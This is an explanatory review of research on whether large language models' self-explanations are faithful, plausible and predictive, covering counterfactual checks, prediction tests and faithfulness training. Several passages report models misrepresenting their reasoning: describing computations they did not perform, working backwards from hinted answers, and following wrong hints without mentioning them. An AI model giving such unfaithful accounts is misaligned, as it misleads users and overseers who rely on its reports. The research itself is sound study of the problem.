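# Explanations written by large language models: how their quality varies by task, and whether coherence can have a universal standard

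## What a model's explanation is and what it can be judged for

A large language model is a computer program that generates text piece by piece, repeatedly computing which continuation is likely given the text so far. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. They usually give reasons with their answers, such as why an employee may be about to resign, why a sentence breaks a rule of grammar, or why a patient probably does not have heart disease. Researchers call these reasons a self-explanation when the model that gave the answer also produced them. Users rely on self-explanations to decide whether to accept an answer, and developers search them for signs of faults in the model. People disagree about how far self-explanations can be relied on, partly because they mean quite different things when they call an explanation good.

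Large language models learn to explain from human writing. Developers train a model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection that includes textbook solutions, forum answers and arguments. They then train it further on sample instructions with suitable responses, and on people's ratings of its output (reinforcement learning from human feedback). Kunz and Kuhlmann (2024) had three raters review GPT-4's responses to 200 instructions for *Properties and Challenges of LLM-Generated Explanations*. The raters found that, like human explanations, the model's explanations often gave only a few of many causes, and often included an example that illustrated the answer but may have played no part in reaching it.

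This training does not obviously give a model a record of its own calculations to consult. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) conclude in *From Plausible to Actionable* that genuine introspection is unlikely, since the same process generates the answer and the explanation. That conclusion may be slightly too strong, because Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) found in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that a model's own explanation predicts its behaviour a little better than an explanation from a different model that gave the same answer.

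### Kinds of explanation

Mayne and colleagues took some of their test questions from a public dataset of heart patients, and one of their descriptions makes a convenient example. A man between 40 and 50 has chest pain, though not of the kind typical of angina. His cholesterol and blood pressure are normal. His ST segment, a stretch of the heart trace, is flat. Does he have heart disease? Suppose that a model answers no, with this explanation (an invented one):

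> He is under 50, and his cholesterol and blood pressure are normal. These facts outweigh the flat ST segment, so heart disease is unlikely.

If the model writes these sentences first and the "no" afterwards, they are a chain of thought. Each new piece of text depends on all the text so far, so a chain of thought can change the answer that follows. In an experiment on opinions about affordable housing, *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) found that asking for a rationale before the answer changed from a fifth to more than a third of the models' choices.

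If the "no" comes first, the same sentences are a post-hoc explanation and can no longer affect the answer. Researchers obtain one by fixing the order of the output. For instance, a prompt in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) has the model fill in an answer field, then a field with one to three sentences on why the answer follows from the supplied text. According to Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show what seems to be a summary of the reasoning. Users of commercial chatbots therefore often see neither the raw chain nor a plain post-hoc explanation.

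Explanations differ in form as well as timing. The explanation of the heart patient is free-form, meaning it is ordinary prose with no fixed fields, length or vocabulary. A constrained explanation has a prescribed form. The model might have to list the words in the description that counted most ("under 50", "normal cholesterol"), or give a counterfactual, which is the input with the smallest edit that would reverse the answer ("had he been over 60, the answer would have been yes"). The prompt that asks for one to three sentences falls in between, because it limits the length but leaves the wording free.

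### What a reader can ask of it

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the reasoning that produced the model's output. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation gives the model's actual grounds. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge is probably worse off than with no explanation.

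They also concluded that asking people to rate explanations measures only plausibility, a point researchers still often ignore. People cannot see whether an explanation matches the model's workings, and they would not need the explanation if they could.

Plausibility also depends on the reader. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that technical vocabulary may persuade a layperson even when a doctor would see the flaw in the argument. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar difference in how people rated three chatbots' replies to 30 medical questions from the public. Ten lay readers rated the three chatbots about equally well, whereas five physicians rated some higher than others. The groups were small and rated different qualities, so this evidence is suggestive at most.

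Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, call an explanation faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they combined to produce the decision. It does not have to be a complete transcript of the computation, which nobody could read. Even so, Jacovi and Goldberg doubted that any method would strictly meet the standard, and proposed treating faithfulness as a matter of degree.

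Simulatability is how well an observer who has read the explanation can predict the model's answers to related inputs. In a test, the observer sees the heart patient, the model's "no" and a second patient who differs in, say, age. The observer then predicts the model's answer for the second patient, once without the explanation and once with it. If the explanation improves the prediction, it carried information about how the model decides. Mayne and colleagues use this improvement to measure faithfulness. It is a reasonable proxy, but simulatability and faithfulness can differ, as one of the cases below shows.

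Factual correctness is whether an explanation's statements about the world are true. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a definition in which the researcher Oana-Maria Camburu warns against confusing faithfulness with correct argumentation for the task, which does not depend on how any model decides. Finally, coherence is how well the parts of an explanation fit together. The word also has narrower meanings, but this one is enough to distinguish coherence from the other four properties.

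The heart patient example shows that any one of the five can fail while the others hold, at least roughly. The table assumes full knowledge of what the model did, which no one has in practice.

| What fails | Explanation of the answer "no" | What the model did, and why the explanation fails |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | "Age 40–50: −2. Normal cholesterol: −1. Flat ST segment: +1. Total −2, which is below zero, so no heart disease." | The model weighed the features in just this way. The account is accurate, but a bare sum gives a patient little reason to believe it. |
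| Faithfulness | "He is under 50, and heart disease is less common at that age, so he probably does not have it." | The description also mentioned a job, and the model answered "no" because of the job. Every younger patient in the test worked and every older one had retired, so observers still predicted the answers. |
| Simulatability | "His age and his normal cholesterol together make heart disease unlikely." | The model used these two factors. The explanation contains no cut-off, so an observer cannot tell what the answer would be for a man of 55. |
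| Factual correctness | "Heart disease does not occur before 50. He is under 50, so he does not have it." | The model applied exactly this rule. A lay reader may well accept it, and it predicts the answer for every patient under 50, but it is false. |
| Coherence | "The flat ST segment points to heart disease. He is under 50 with normal cholesterol. So he does not have it." | The model used all three factors, and age and cholesterol prevailed. No sentence explains why the evidence for disease gave way, though a hurried reader may not notice. |

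The case of the patient with a job shows why simulatability cannot simply replace faithfulness. The explanation passes because the test contains no young man without work. If the test included one, the observer's prediction would fail. A simulatability score is therefore only as good as the choice of related inputs. The two properties are hardest to tell apart in the explanation that lacks a cut-off, since one could also call it incomplete and hence not fully faithful.

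### Bad reasoning honestly told, and good reasoning that never happened

The explanation that uses the false rule about age is a faithful account of bad reasoning. Barez and colleagues do not strictly require a faithful explanation to show sound reasoning, since the model can reason wrongly. Such an account is useful to a developer, who can see the faulty rule and correct it, but it could harm a patient who believes it.

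The opposite also happens, when a model gives a convincing account of reasoning that never took place. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how the company's researchers tried to trace the computations inside its model Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. They found two parallel paths, one that estimated the sum and another that worked out its last digit. When asked how it had got 95, the model described the method taught in school, carrying the 1. The answer and the arithmetic in the explanation were correct, but the explanation misdescribed how the model had computed the sum. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums from people's explanations but had to develop its own way of doing them, which fits the account of training above.

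A chain of thought can go wrong in the same way, even though it comes before the answer. When Claude needed the cosine of a large number, it sometimes described a calculation that the researchers found no trace of. When the prompt hinted at an answer, it sometimes worked backwards from the hint to find intermediate steps that led to it. For the square root of 0.64, however, the written steps matched the internal ones. The tracing method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, so the failure to find the cosine calculation is weaker evidence of a mismatch than the addition example, where the researchers identified what the model did instead.

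### The pull towards convincing prose

In *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024) argued that this mismatch is to be expected, because training on human text rewards human-sounding answers and human feedback rewards responses that seem coherent to the rater. Neither step checks an explanation against the model's computation, so in their view explanations are plausible by default but not guaranteed to be faithful. They imagined a model that predicts epilepsy from the number of days since the patient's last visit, while its explanation cites the blood counts and hormone levels a physician would hope to see. But they did not want faithfulness in every case. A student who asks for the value of 5! needs to see 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, even if the model had simply memorised 120.

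This was an argument from how training works, supported by examples and not by an experiment, though people often cite it as a finding that models' explanations are written to convince. Other work from that year gave more mixed evidence. Kunz and Kuhlmann found at most one misleading explanation among 137, but suspected that their questions were too easy. When they tried a less familiar sum, 1/7 + 1/17 + 0.54, GPT-4 answered 0.8117 (the true value is about 0.742) and explained that the fractions make 0.7117 and that 0.54 is then added, but those figures do not add up to its answer. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) found that more plausible explanations tended to be more faithful, in a sample it described as limited.

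Later experiments mostly confirm that models' explanations are persuasive. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) collected 3,000 human ratings of answers to commonsense questions and found that model-written arguments for or against an answer shifted people's judgements, even though people don't need an expert for such questions. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations appeared to make people rely more on a model's predictions without making their decisions more accurate on average.

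Palod and colleagues asked high-school graduates to judge whether answers to hard science and mathematics problems were right. Half the answers were wrong. They call reasoning traces and post-hoc explanations "persuasive but not informative", though their results are slightly more favourable than that. With a post-hoc explanation in favour of the answer, participants accepted 74% of the correct answers, up from 60% with no explanation, and 58% of the wrong ones, up from 54%. With 25 people in each group, the rise for wrong answers could easily be chance. More tellingly, participants found the post-hoc explanation helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer in 83% of cases, against 57% for the actual reasoning trace, even though the post-hoc explanations were written by a second model that had not produced the answers.

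The newer evidence on faithfulness is mixed. Afolabi and colleagues added a wrong hint to medical exam questions, and the three models they tested, all from 2025, chose the hinted option in 74% to 85% of cases. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint about half the time, while ChatGPT's and Gemini's almost never did. Mayne and colleagues found that explanations helped observers predict the behaviour of all 18 models they tested, although between 5% and 15% of the explanations were badly misleading. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) partly reconciles these results. Larger models produced counterfactual edits that were both more faithful and closer to the evidence people would pick, but prompting a model with a rationale brought its edits closer to human reasoning and made them less faithful. So asking for a more convincing explanation can make it less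 faithful, even though plausibility and faithfulness can both improve as models grow. The 2024 argument was right about the pull towards convincing prose, but that does not make the explanations uninformative.

Jacovi and Goldberg suspected that an explanation method might be faithful enough for judging the sentiment of film reviews but not for answering questions. If so, it would be a mistake to give a single verdict on "model explanations" across all tasks.

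Free prose is harder to measure than a list of important words, which can be tested by removing the words and seeing whether the answer changes. A sentence such as "These facts outweigh the flat ST segment" does not specify what to change or what result would refute it.

A universal standard for coherence would mean one definition, one measure and one pass mark for explanations on every task. Researchers do not even distinguish coherence from related terms. Agarwal and colleagues define a plausible explanation as one that is "coherent with human reasoning and understanding", which makes coherence a relation between the text and its reader. But the incoherent explanation of the heart patient has a gap in it whether or not any reader notices. The explanations people give do not provide a ready-made standard either. Kunz and Kuhlmann observe that an excuse for being late to dinner and a mathematical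 proof are both explanations but have little in common.

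## The argument from task dependence to general distrust

Jacovi and Goldberg suspected that explanations are more faithful on some tasks than on others. Checking this requires a test that works the same way on several tasks. In *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) built one for three constrained forms of explanation, and the results differed greatly between tasks. They concluded that people should not trust self-explanations in general, including the free-form ones they had not tested. Their measurements justify caution but don't fully support such a broad conclusion.

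### Checking an explanation against behaviour

The test is a self-consistency check. An explanation implies how the model would behave on a different input, so the experimenter changes the input and runs the model again to see whether it behaves that way. In the main example, a user asks Llama 2 70B, a chat model Meta released in 2023, whether a candidate is a good fit for a senior software engineering job.

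1. **Answer.** The résumé lists a bachelor's degree in biology, and the model answers no.
2. **Explanation.** The user asks for an edit of at most five words that would make the model answer yes. The model replaces the biology degree with one in computer science.
3. **Fresh session.** The experimenter opens a new conversation and asks the original question about the edited résumé.
4. **Comparison.** The model now answers yes, as the edit implied, so the explanation counts as faithful. A second no would have made it unfaithful.

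The edit explains the answer because the two résumés differ only in the degree, so the degree must have been enough to change the outcome. The same method could expose a bias. Madsen and colleagues mention a hiring system at Amazon that in 2018 counted "women's chess club" against a candidate and "chess club" in the candidate's favour. If deleting "women's" changed the system's answer to yes, the edit would reveal this bias.

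The session has to be fresh because the first conversation contains a request for the opposite answer, and the model might just comply with it. In *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) ran the last step with and without the earlier conversation in view. When the model could still see that conversation, far more edits passed on school mathematics problems, but fewer passed on some other tasks.

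When asked for a list of important words, the model has to name the words needed to determine the answer. The experimenter blanks them out and repeats the question in a fresh session, allowing "unknown" as an answer. The list passes if the model can no longer answer. Given a scathing review of a film about the outlaw Ned Kelly, Llama 2 70B listed "awful" and "worst". It still called the review negative with both words blanked out, so the list failed.

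Redaction differs only in that the model blanks out the words itself and returns the altered text. For the same review, Llama 2 removed "Kelly", "America" and "Irish" but left "awful" and "worst", and this explanation failed too. A model could pass every time by blanking out the whole text, though Madsen and colleagues saw no model do this.

Some researchers object that such checks measure only the consistency of a model's outputs, which is less than faithfulness.

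### Results for the models of 2023

Madsen and colleagues ran the checks on four public datasets. The table gives the results for Llama 2 70B, the model they studied most closely.

| Dataset | Task | Test items | Did counterfactual edits pass consistently? | Did word lists pass consistently? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Judge whether a film review is positive or negative | 25,000 | Yes | No |
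| bAbI-1 | Say where a person is after a tiny artificial story | 1,000 | No | Yes |
| MCTest | Answer a multiple-choice question about a story | 600 | No | No |
| RTE | Say whether a statement follows from a passage | 277 | No | Yes |

Redaction gave much the same results as word lists. The wording of the request mattered little for this model. For instance, asking what "a human" would answer instead of what "you" would answer made almost no difference.

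The other models, also from 2023, were a smaller Llama 2, two sizes of Falcon, and Mistral 7B. They had different strengths. On film reviews, counterfactual edits were the most faithful form of explanation for Llama 2, word lists for Mistral, and redactions for Falcon 40B. Larger models usually did better, but on the bAbI-1 stories Falcon 40B's redactions passed less often than Falcon 7B's.

The experimenters kept only the items that a model had answered correctly. Otherwise, a request to turn a favourable review negative would seem to succeed whenever the model had already misclassified the review as negative. But the models differed a lot in accuracy, so each result is based on a different selection of items.

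### The argument

The step from these results to general distrust takes up only a few sentences of the paper. Spelled out, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Where researchers can test self-explanations, faithfulness varies with the task, the model and the form of explanation.
2. Researchers cannot run self-consistency checks on free-form explanations.
3. Nothing suggests that free-form explanations do better. In the authors' words, there is "no reason to trust more free-form explanations".
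4. So people should not trust self-explanations in general.

The conclusion has a weak reading and a strong one. On the weak reading, we should not believe an explanation just because a model gave it. Poor results on a few tasks are enough to establish this. Madsen and colleagues add the practical reason that ordinary users will not search for a prompt that works, so even one natural phrasing that yields unfaithful explanations is a serious problem.

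On the strong reading, people should distrust self-explanations on every task, tested or not. This conclusion needs much more support. Faithfulness itself, not just pass rates, would have to vary by task, and the results for constrained explanations would have to be evidence about free prose.

### What passes and failures are worth

A model can fail the check for reasons that have little to do with how well it explains itself. One of the bAbI-1 stories reads "Mary went back to the office. Then, John went back to the bathroom." Asked for an edit that would put Mary in the hallway, Llama 2 70B correctly changed "office" to "hallway". Given the new story in the fresh session, it answered "office" again. The edit was still a wrong prediction of the model's behaviour, so the failure is real in that sense, but the model probably misread the story.

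Scoring caused another failure. An RTE passage reported that Microsoft was raising the storage limit of its Hotmail service to 250MB, and the model had to edit the passage so that this claim no longer followed. It removed the figure. Given the edited passage in a fresh session, it answered "unknown", but the scoring required "no", so the edit counted as unfaithful. "Unknown" was an option only because the other two forms of explanation needed it. Nobody has counted how many RTE failures have this cause.

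A model can also misunderstand the request. Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models*, asked for counterfactual edits to film reviews and to food recall notices, which the models had to sort by type of hazard. For the two larger of their three models, 94% and 95% of the edits to reviews changed the answer, against 29% and 41% of the edits to recall notices. In the notices, Llama 3 8B often replaced one hazard with another of the same type, such as salmonella with E. coli, and the Gemma models tended only to put "salmonella" in bold. The prompt had not named a type to change to, and the researchers suspected that naming one would help. If so, a few extra words in the prompt might remove much of what looks like strong task dependence.

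Madsen and colleagues concede that a failed check doesn't show whether the model is unable to explain itself or whether another prompt would have worked.

Passes can also mislead. Llama 2 70B was told to make the Ned Kelly review positive with as few edits as possible, but it wrote an entirely new review that called the film thrilling and a "must-see". The model classified the new text as positive, so the explanation passed, but this shows only that the model can recognise praise.

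Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, measured how common such overshooting is. They described people or houses by two to four features, such as a house's floor area, and ran each model on every possible combination, between 1,600 and 1,936 per task, to find the smallest edit that would change any given answer. OpenAI's o3 passed the check every time on all three tasks, but its edits went further than necessary by 16%, 42% and 50% of the largest distance possible in the data. When o3 had to turn a cheaper house into one worth over $1.5 million, it gave the house the maximum of every feature in 46% of cases, with five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet.

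The researchers then told the models to make the smallest edit that would work. On the task of predicting a person's income, the seven models' average pass rate fell from 97% to 36% because the edits were now too small. The same models on the same task look almost perfectly faithful or mostly unfaithful, depending on one instruction. A high pass rate is weak evidence of faithfulness without measuring the size of the edits.

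### Whether faithfulness itself varies

Pass rates from different tasks are also hard to compare. A word list passes only if it contains every clue that would be enough for an answer. A bad review is usually full of complaints, and the Ned Kelly review still reads as negative without "awful" and "worst". A bAbI-1 story has only about two relevant words. So word lists may have passed on bAbI-1 and failed on IMDB because the stories contain fewer clues than the reviews, even if the model could identify its own reasons equally well on both tasks.

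Long lists also have an advantage. For the Hotmail passage, Llama 2 listed eight words and phrases, including the names of three rival companies that have no bearing on the answer. The experimenters blanked out all of them except "rivals", which left the passage unanswerable, so the list passed.

The difficulty of a counterfactual edit depends on the answer it has to produce. A film review has only two possible answers, and the edit has to produce the other one, whereas in the mathematics task of Dehghanighobadi and colleagues it had to produce a particular number. One problem, about the weight of a box of sweets, had the answer 16 pounds, and Llama 3.1 70B had to rewrite it so that the answer would be 25. The model raised the first quantity from 2 pounds to 3, which makes the correct answer 22, and got 26 when it solved the new problem afresh. Raising the quantity to 3.5 pounds would have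 worked. Most of the seven models passed in fewer than 10% of cases on this dataset. Much of that must be due to trouble with arithmetic, but users who rely on such an edit will be misled whatever the cause.

Some of the variation also disappears as models grow. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* adapted the counterfactual check of Madsen and colleagues for ten 2024 models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. The tasks were film reviews and a test of whether one sentence follows from another. With the basic prompt, the smallest Qwen model passed on 17% of the reviews and 53% of the sentence pairs, a gap of 36 points. The largest passed on 94% of both. Between the smallest and largest Llama models, the gap shrank from 19 points to 5. Measured by edit distance, the largest models left between 77% and 88% of the text unchanged, so they didn't pass simply by rewriting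 everything, although a fifth of a long review is still a lot to change.

So faithfulness probably varies by task, and the mathematics results suggest that it still did in models available in early 2025. But the pattern for Llama 2 reflects a mixture of faithfulness, reading ability, scoring and the number of clues in a text, and nobody has separated their effects. Similar scores for large models on two easy tasks don't show that the variation has disappeared.

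### Trust by task

If the variation is real, it could be a reason to trust some explanations more than others, rather than to distrust them all. If edits to film reviews pass 94% of the time and edits to mathematics problems pass under 10% of the time, a sensible user would rely on the first and disregard the second. A user who distrusted all explanations would ignore this difference, which is the experiments' main finding.

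A user can check a single edit in a constrained explanation with one more query to the model, as Randl and colleagues recommend. A recruiter who wants to know whether the biology degree decided the outcome can paste the edited résumé into a new conversation and see whether the model's answer changes, without having to trust the explanation.

Trusting explanations by task is difficult because it requires knowing the pass rate for the task and model in question. Pass rates do not carry over well between models, as they differed among Llama 2, Mistral and Falcon on the same film reviews, and companies replace their models often. A firm that uses one model for one kind of decision can measure the rate itself, but a person who asks a chatbot about a rash one day and a tenancy agreement the next cannot. For that person, the advice of Madsen and colleagues is a reasonable default.

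### From constrained explanations to free prose

The argument is weakest when it extends to explanations that the checks can't test. The lack of a test reflects the limits of researchers' tools, and an untested explanation may or may not be faithful. Madsen and colleagues were right in 2024 that they had no reason to think free-form explanations did better, but they also had little reason to think such explanations did worse.

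The three constrained forms leave out things that a model might truthfully say. The best account of the Ned Kelly verdict is probably something like "nearly every sentence of this review is a complaint", which neither a list of words nor an edited review can express. But free prose gives a model far more room for convincing remarks that imply nothing about its behaviour, and its training encourages such remarks. The natural response would be to suspend judgement, at least until someone finds a way to test free prose directly. Some later tests do this, including the prediction test of Mayne and colleagues.

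Madsen and colleagues also suggested treating faithfulness as a problem of generalization. Researchers could train a model to give faithful explanations of one form, such as counterfactual edits, and then check whether its word lists and redactions also improve. If they did, the model would seem to have learned something general about explaining itself, which would give researchers some reason to expect better free-form explanations too.

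Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, carried out much of this proposal. They used two sizes of Tulu 2, a version of Llama 2 that was already old at the time. The tasks were judging the sentiment of tweets, judging whether one sentence implies another, and sorting news headlines by topic.

The first obstacle was that nobody knows what a truly faithful explanation would be, so there are no correct examples to train on. The researchers made approximate ones. They blanked out each word of a text in turn and measured how far the model's probability for its own answer fell:

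influence of a word = p(answer | full text) − p(answer | text without the word)

The most influential word was treated as the correct explanation. For "I hate waking up early", the correct word list would be "hate", the redaction would blank out "hate", and the counterfactual edit would be "I love waking up early". Even explanations built this way often failed the check, since a single word seldom decides the answer. For the larger model, 30% of the word lists built this way for tweets passed, compared with 13% of the lists the model wrote itself.

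The table shows the share of explanations from the larger model (13 billion parameters) that passed before and after training. The researchers used the same task and form for training and testing.

| Form of explanation | Tweets | Sentence pairs | Headlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 14.0% → 25.5% | 17.7% → 29.9% | 18.5% → 28.1% |
| Redaction | 11.0% → 20.4% | 31.7% → 30.6% | 14.9% → 26.5% |
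| Counterfactual edit | 30.3% → 59.5% | 24.3% → 19.2% | 4.9% → 41.7% |

Training improved faithfulness in seven of the nine cases. As a control, the researchers trained other copies of the model on the correct answers without explanations. This mostly left faithfulness unchanged or lowered it, so practice at the task does not account for the gains.

Transfer to new tasks was modest and depended on the form of explanation. After the larger model was trained on word lists for tweets, the pass rate of its word lists rose by 7.2 percentage points on sentence pairs, to only about 25%, and by 4.4 points on headlines, to only about 23%. Redactions and counterfactual edits did not reliably improve on tasks the model had not been trained on.

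Doi and colleagues also report consistent transfer between forms. For example, a model trained to list words for tweets became better at redacting and editing them. This result matters most for the proposal, but the evidence is thin in places. They discarded every explanation that broke the instructions, such as by changing more than one word, and a model trained on one form often broke the instructions for another. The model trained on word lists produced only 175 usable redactions from 5,000 tweets and one from 5,000 headlines. The usable explanations may well be the easy cases.

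Only later work has examined free prose. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) inserted a word into a question and checked whether the model's answer changed and whether its free-form explanation mentioned the word. In one of their examples, the question is why Jordan stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and the inserted word is "secretly". A faithful explanation should mention the secrecy if the insertion changes the answer from "to be helpful" to "to take credit", but not if the answer stays the same.

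They first trained models to answer yes or no when asked whether an inserted word had changed their answer. The correlation between these replies and the truth rose from near zero to over 0.66. Yet when the same models explained their answers in prose, they still struggled to mention the words they could now identify as decisive. This counts against the hope behind the generalization proposal, because a model can evidently learn to report an influence in yes-or-no replies and still omit it from its free-form explanations.

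Rewarding the prose itself worked better. Cheah and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which strengthens the responses that earn a reward. They rewarded explanations for mentioning an inserted word when it had changed the answer and for omitting it when it had not. The correlation between influence and mention rose from near zero to as much as 0.664, and reached 0.691 on a set of questions the models had not trained on. The score covers only the inserted word, so the rest of an explanation could still be invented. Transfer to a different kind of influence was also weak. After training on random words, Llama 3.1 8B became slightly better at disclosing the effect of phrases that hinted at the user's opinion, but training on those phrases did not help it with random words. Qwen3 8B did not show the same transfer. A model trained to disclose one kind of influence may therefore still leave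 out another.

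## How well explanations predict a model's behaviour, task by task

Cheah and colleagues' test covers one inserted word at a time, whereas a prediction test covers the whole explanation, because an observer can use any part of it to predict how the model will answer another question. Researchers have run prediction tests on tasks as different as diagnosing diabetes and summarising news. The scores vary widely, partly because of the tasks and partly because of how each team set up its test.

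### How the test developed

The earlier example involved predicting the model's answer for a second heart patient, which *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* calls counterfactual simulation. In forward simulation, the observer reads an input and the explanation, then predicts the model's answer to that same input.

Forward simulation has an obvious weakness. An explanation that ends "so heart disease is unlikely" gives the answer away, and the observer learns nothing about how the model decides. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, estimated that even human-written explanations gave the answer away about 85% of the time for commonsense questions and 97% of the time for pairs of sentences. They made two corrections. They subtracted the observer's accuracy without the explanation, so that an explanation earned no credit for an answer the observer could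 guess anyway. They also calculated this gain separately for explanations that gave the answer away and explanations that did not, and averaged the two:

score = ½ × (gain where the explanation gives the answer away + gain where it does not)

Human-written explanations scored 14.7 percentage points on the commonsense questions and 4.3 on the sentence pairs. Hase and colleagues warned against comparing such figures directly, because the figures depend on each task's difficulty. An observer who can already predict nearly every answer can gain little from an explanation. The same caution applies to most later comparisons between tasks.

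Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, applied counterfactual simulation to free-form explanations. In one of their examples, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a bacon, lettuce and tomato sandwich in Casablanca, because most people in Morocco are Muslim and pork is uncommon there. A reader would expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 answered that pork belly is not hard to find in Casablanca. The explanation was coherent and its background facts were correct, but it misled the reader about how the model would answer a related question.

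They defined two measures over the follow-up questions for which an explanation allows a prediction:

precision = share of these questions that the model answers as the reader predicted

generality = 1 − average similarity between these questions

An explanation about all meat is more general than one about pork because it applies to a wider variety of questions. It need not be more precise, and precision was uncorrelated with generality.

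Precision averaged 79.8% on factual yes-or-no questions and 89.0% on judging which of two replies people would prefer. The models (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) were worse at the preference task, so explanations were not simply more precise on easier tasks. But humans made the predictions for the factual questions and GPT-4 made them for the preferences, which could account for some of the gap. Chen and colleagues also did not measure how well the observers would have done without explanations. Random guessing would predict half of all yes-or-no answers, so 80% is less impressive than it sounds. Their clearest result is that plausibility had almost no correlation with precision (0.012).

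### Normalised gain

Mayne and colleagues, in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, combined the counterfactual questions with the subtraction. They also divided by the room for improvement:

normalised simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

A normalised gain of 1 means that the explanations make every prediction correct, 0 means that they don't help, and a negative value means that they mislead on balance. If explanations raise an observer's accuracy from 70% to 79%, they remove 9 of the 30 errors in every hundred predictions, so the gain is 0.3. Raising accuracy from 90% to 93% removes 3 of 10 errors, which is also a gain of 0.3.

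Normalising the gain makes explanations of predictable and unpredictable models easier to compare, but it hides the fact that the explanations in the first case correct three times as many predictions, which matters to users. The normalised gain is also less stable when the observer starts from a high accuracy. One extra percentage point of accuracy raises it by 3 points in the first case and 10 in the second.

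### Eighteen models and seven datasets

Mayne and colleagues tested models that were current in January 2026. In six of their seven datasets, the model predicts a yes-or-no outcome for a person described by a few features. Depending on the dataset, it predicts whether the person has heart disease, has diabetes, will have a recurrence of breast cancer, will leave their employer, earns over $50,000, or will open a savings deposit at their bank. The seventh dataset, Moral Machines, consists of dilemmas in which a self-driving car with failed brakes must kill one of two groups.

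Earlier researchers had often made counterfactuals by inserting random words or asking a language model for variations. Mayne and colleagues instead looked for another person in the same data who differed in at most two features. The resulting pairs were realistic, such as two patients who differ only in age and cholesterol. Each dataset supplied 1,000 pairs, for 7,000 in total. Five other models, or in some cases the same ones, acted as predictors, and the researchers averaged their accuracy. Along with each free-form explanation, the predictors saw a list of the factors that the model called most important.

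The table shows the lowest and highest scores among the 18 models, along with three of the leading commercial models.

| Model | Predictors' accuracy without explanation | With explanation | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 36.5% |

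Very small models explained themselves poorly, but above a modest size, larger models were not clearly better. Gemma 3 4B, which can run on a laptop, had the best score. Explanations could help even when the models' answers were wrong. No model got more than 61% of the heart disease questions right, which is not much better than guessing.

The researchers also followed one model family, Olmo 3, through its training. The gain stayed flat or fell while the models learned to predict text, then rose during the later stages that turned them into assistants. Those stages include training on preferences between responses, which Agarwal and colleagues expected to favour convincing explanations over faithful ones. The result comes from only one family, but it suggests that such training need not make explanations less informative.

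Reasoning was not more predictive when the model wrote it before the answer. For the Qwen 3 models, the explanation that users see helped predictors more than the chain of thought, which was about five times as long. Chen and colleagues had also found no clear difference between chains of thought and post-hoc explanations. These comparisons do not show whether a chain of thought affects the answer.

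### How much comes from the model's self-knowledge

Almost any sensible explanation might help a predictor, even one written by another model. When Mayne and colleagues replaced models' own explanations with ones from other model families, the normalised gain fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 points, depending on the family. For the GPT-5 family, for example, it fell from 35.9% to 31.7%.

In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a saleswoman would soon leave her company. GPT-5.2 emphasised that she had been there for under three years, and Claude emphasised her low pay for someone of her age and education. Both models then made a prediction for a counterfactual employee who had a higher degree and had been there for three to five years. GPT-5.2 predicted that she would stay, and Claude predicted that she would leave. All five predictors predicted both models' answers correctly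 when they had each model's own explanation, and got both wrong when they had the other model's.

This is good evidence that explanations contain some information specific to the model. But borrowed explanations still produced roughly 90% of the gain, so most of it does not depend on self-knowledge. Part of the gain seems to come from correcting the predictors' habitual errors. In cases where the model's answer had stayed the same, Qwen 3 32B wrongly predicted a change 39% of the time without an explanation and 20% of the time with one. An explanation can reduce such errors just by stating which facts usually matter for the task, so a gain of 35% does not mean that the model has revealed 35% of how it decides.

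### Misleading explanations

Mayne and colleagues call 5% to 15% of explanations highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors gave the wrong answer after seeing the explanation. This measure doesn't take into account whether the predictors would have been right without the explanation, so some of these explanations may only have failed to help.

In one dilemma, a car could continue into a barrier, killing the four men in the car, or swerve and kill four women crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and explained that the car should not be deliberately redirected into pedestrians. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 made the same choices and also cited a principle against active harm. Anyone who believed these explanations would have wrongly predicted that the models would choose to continue into the barrier again.

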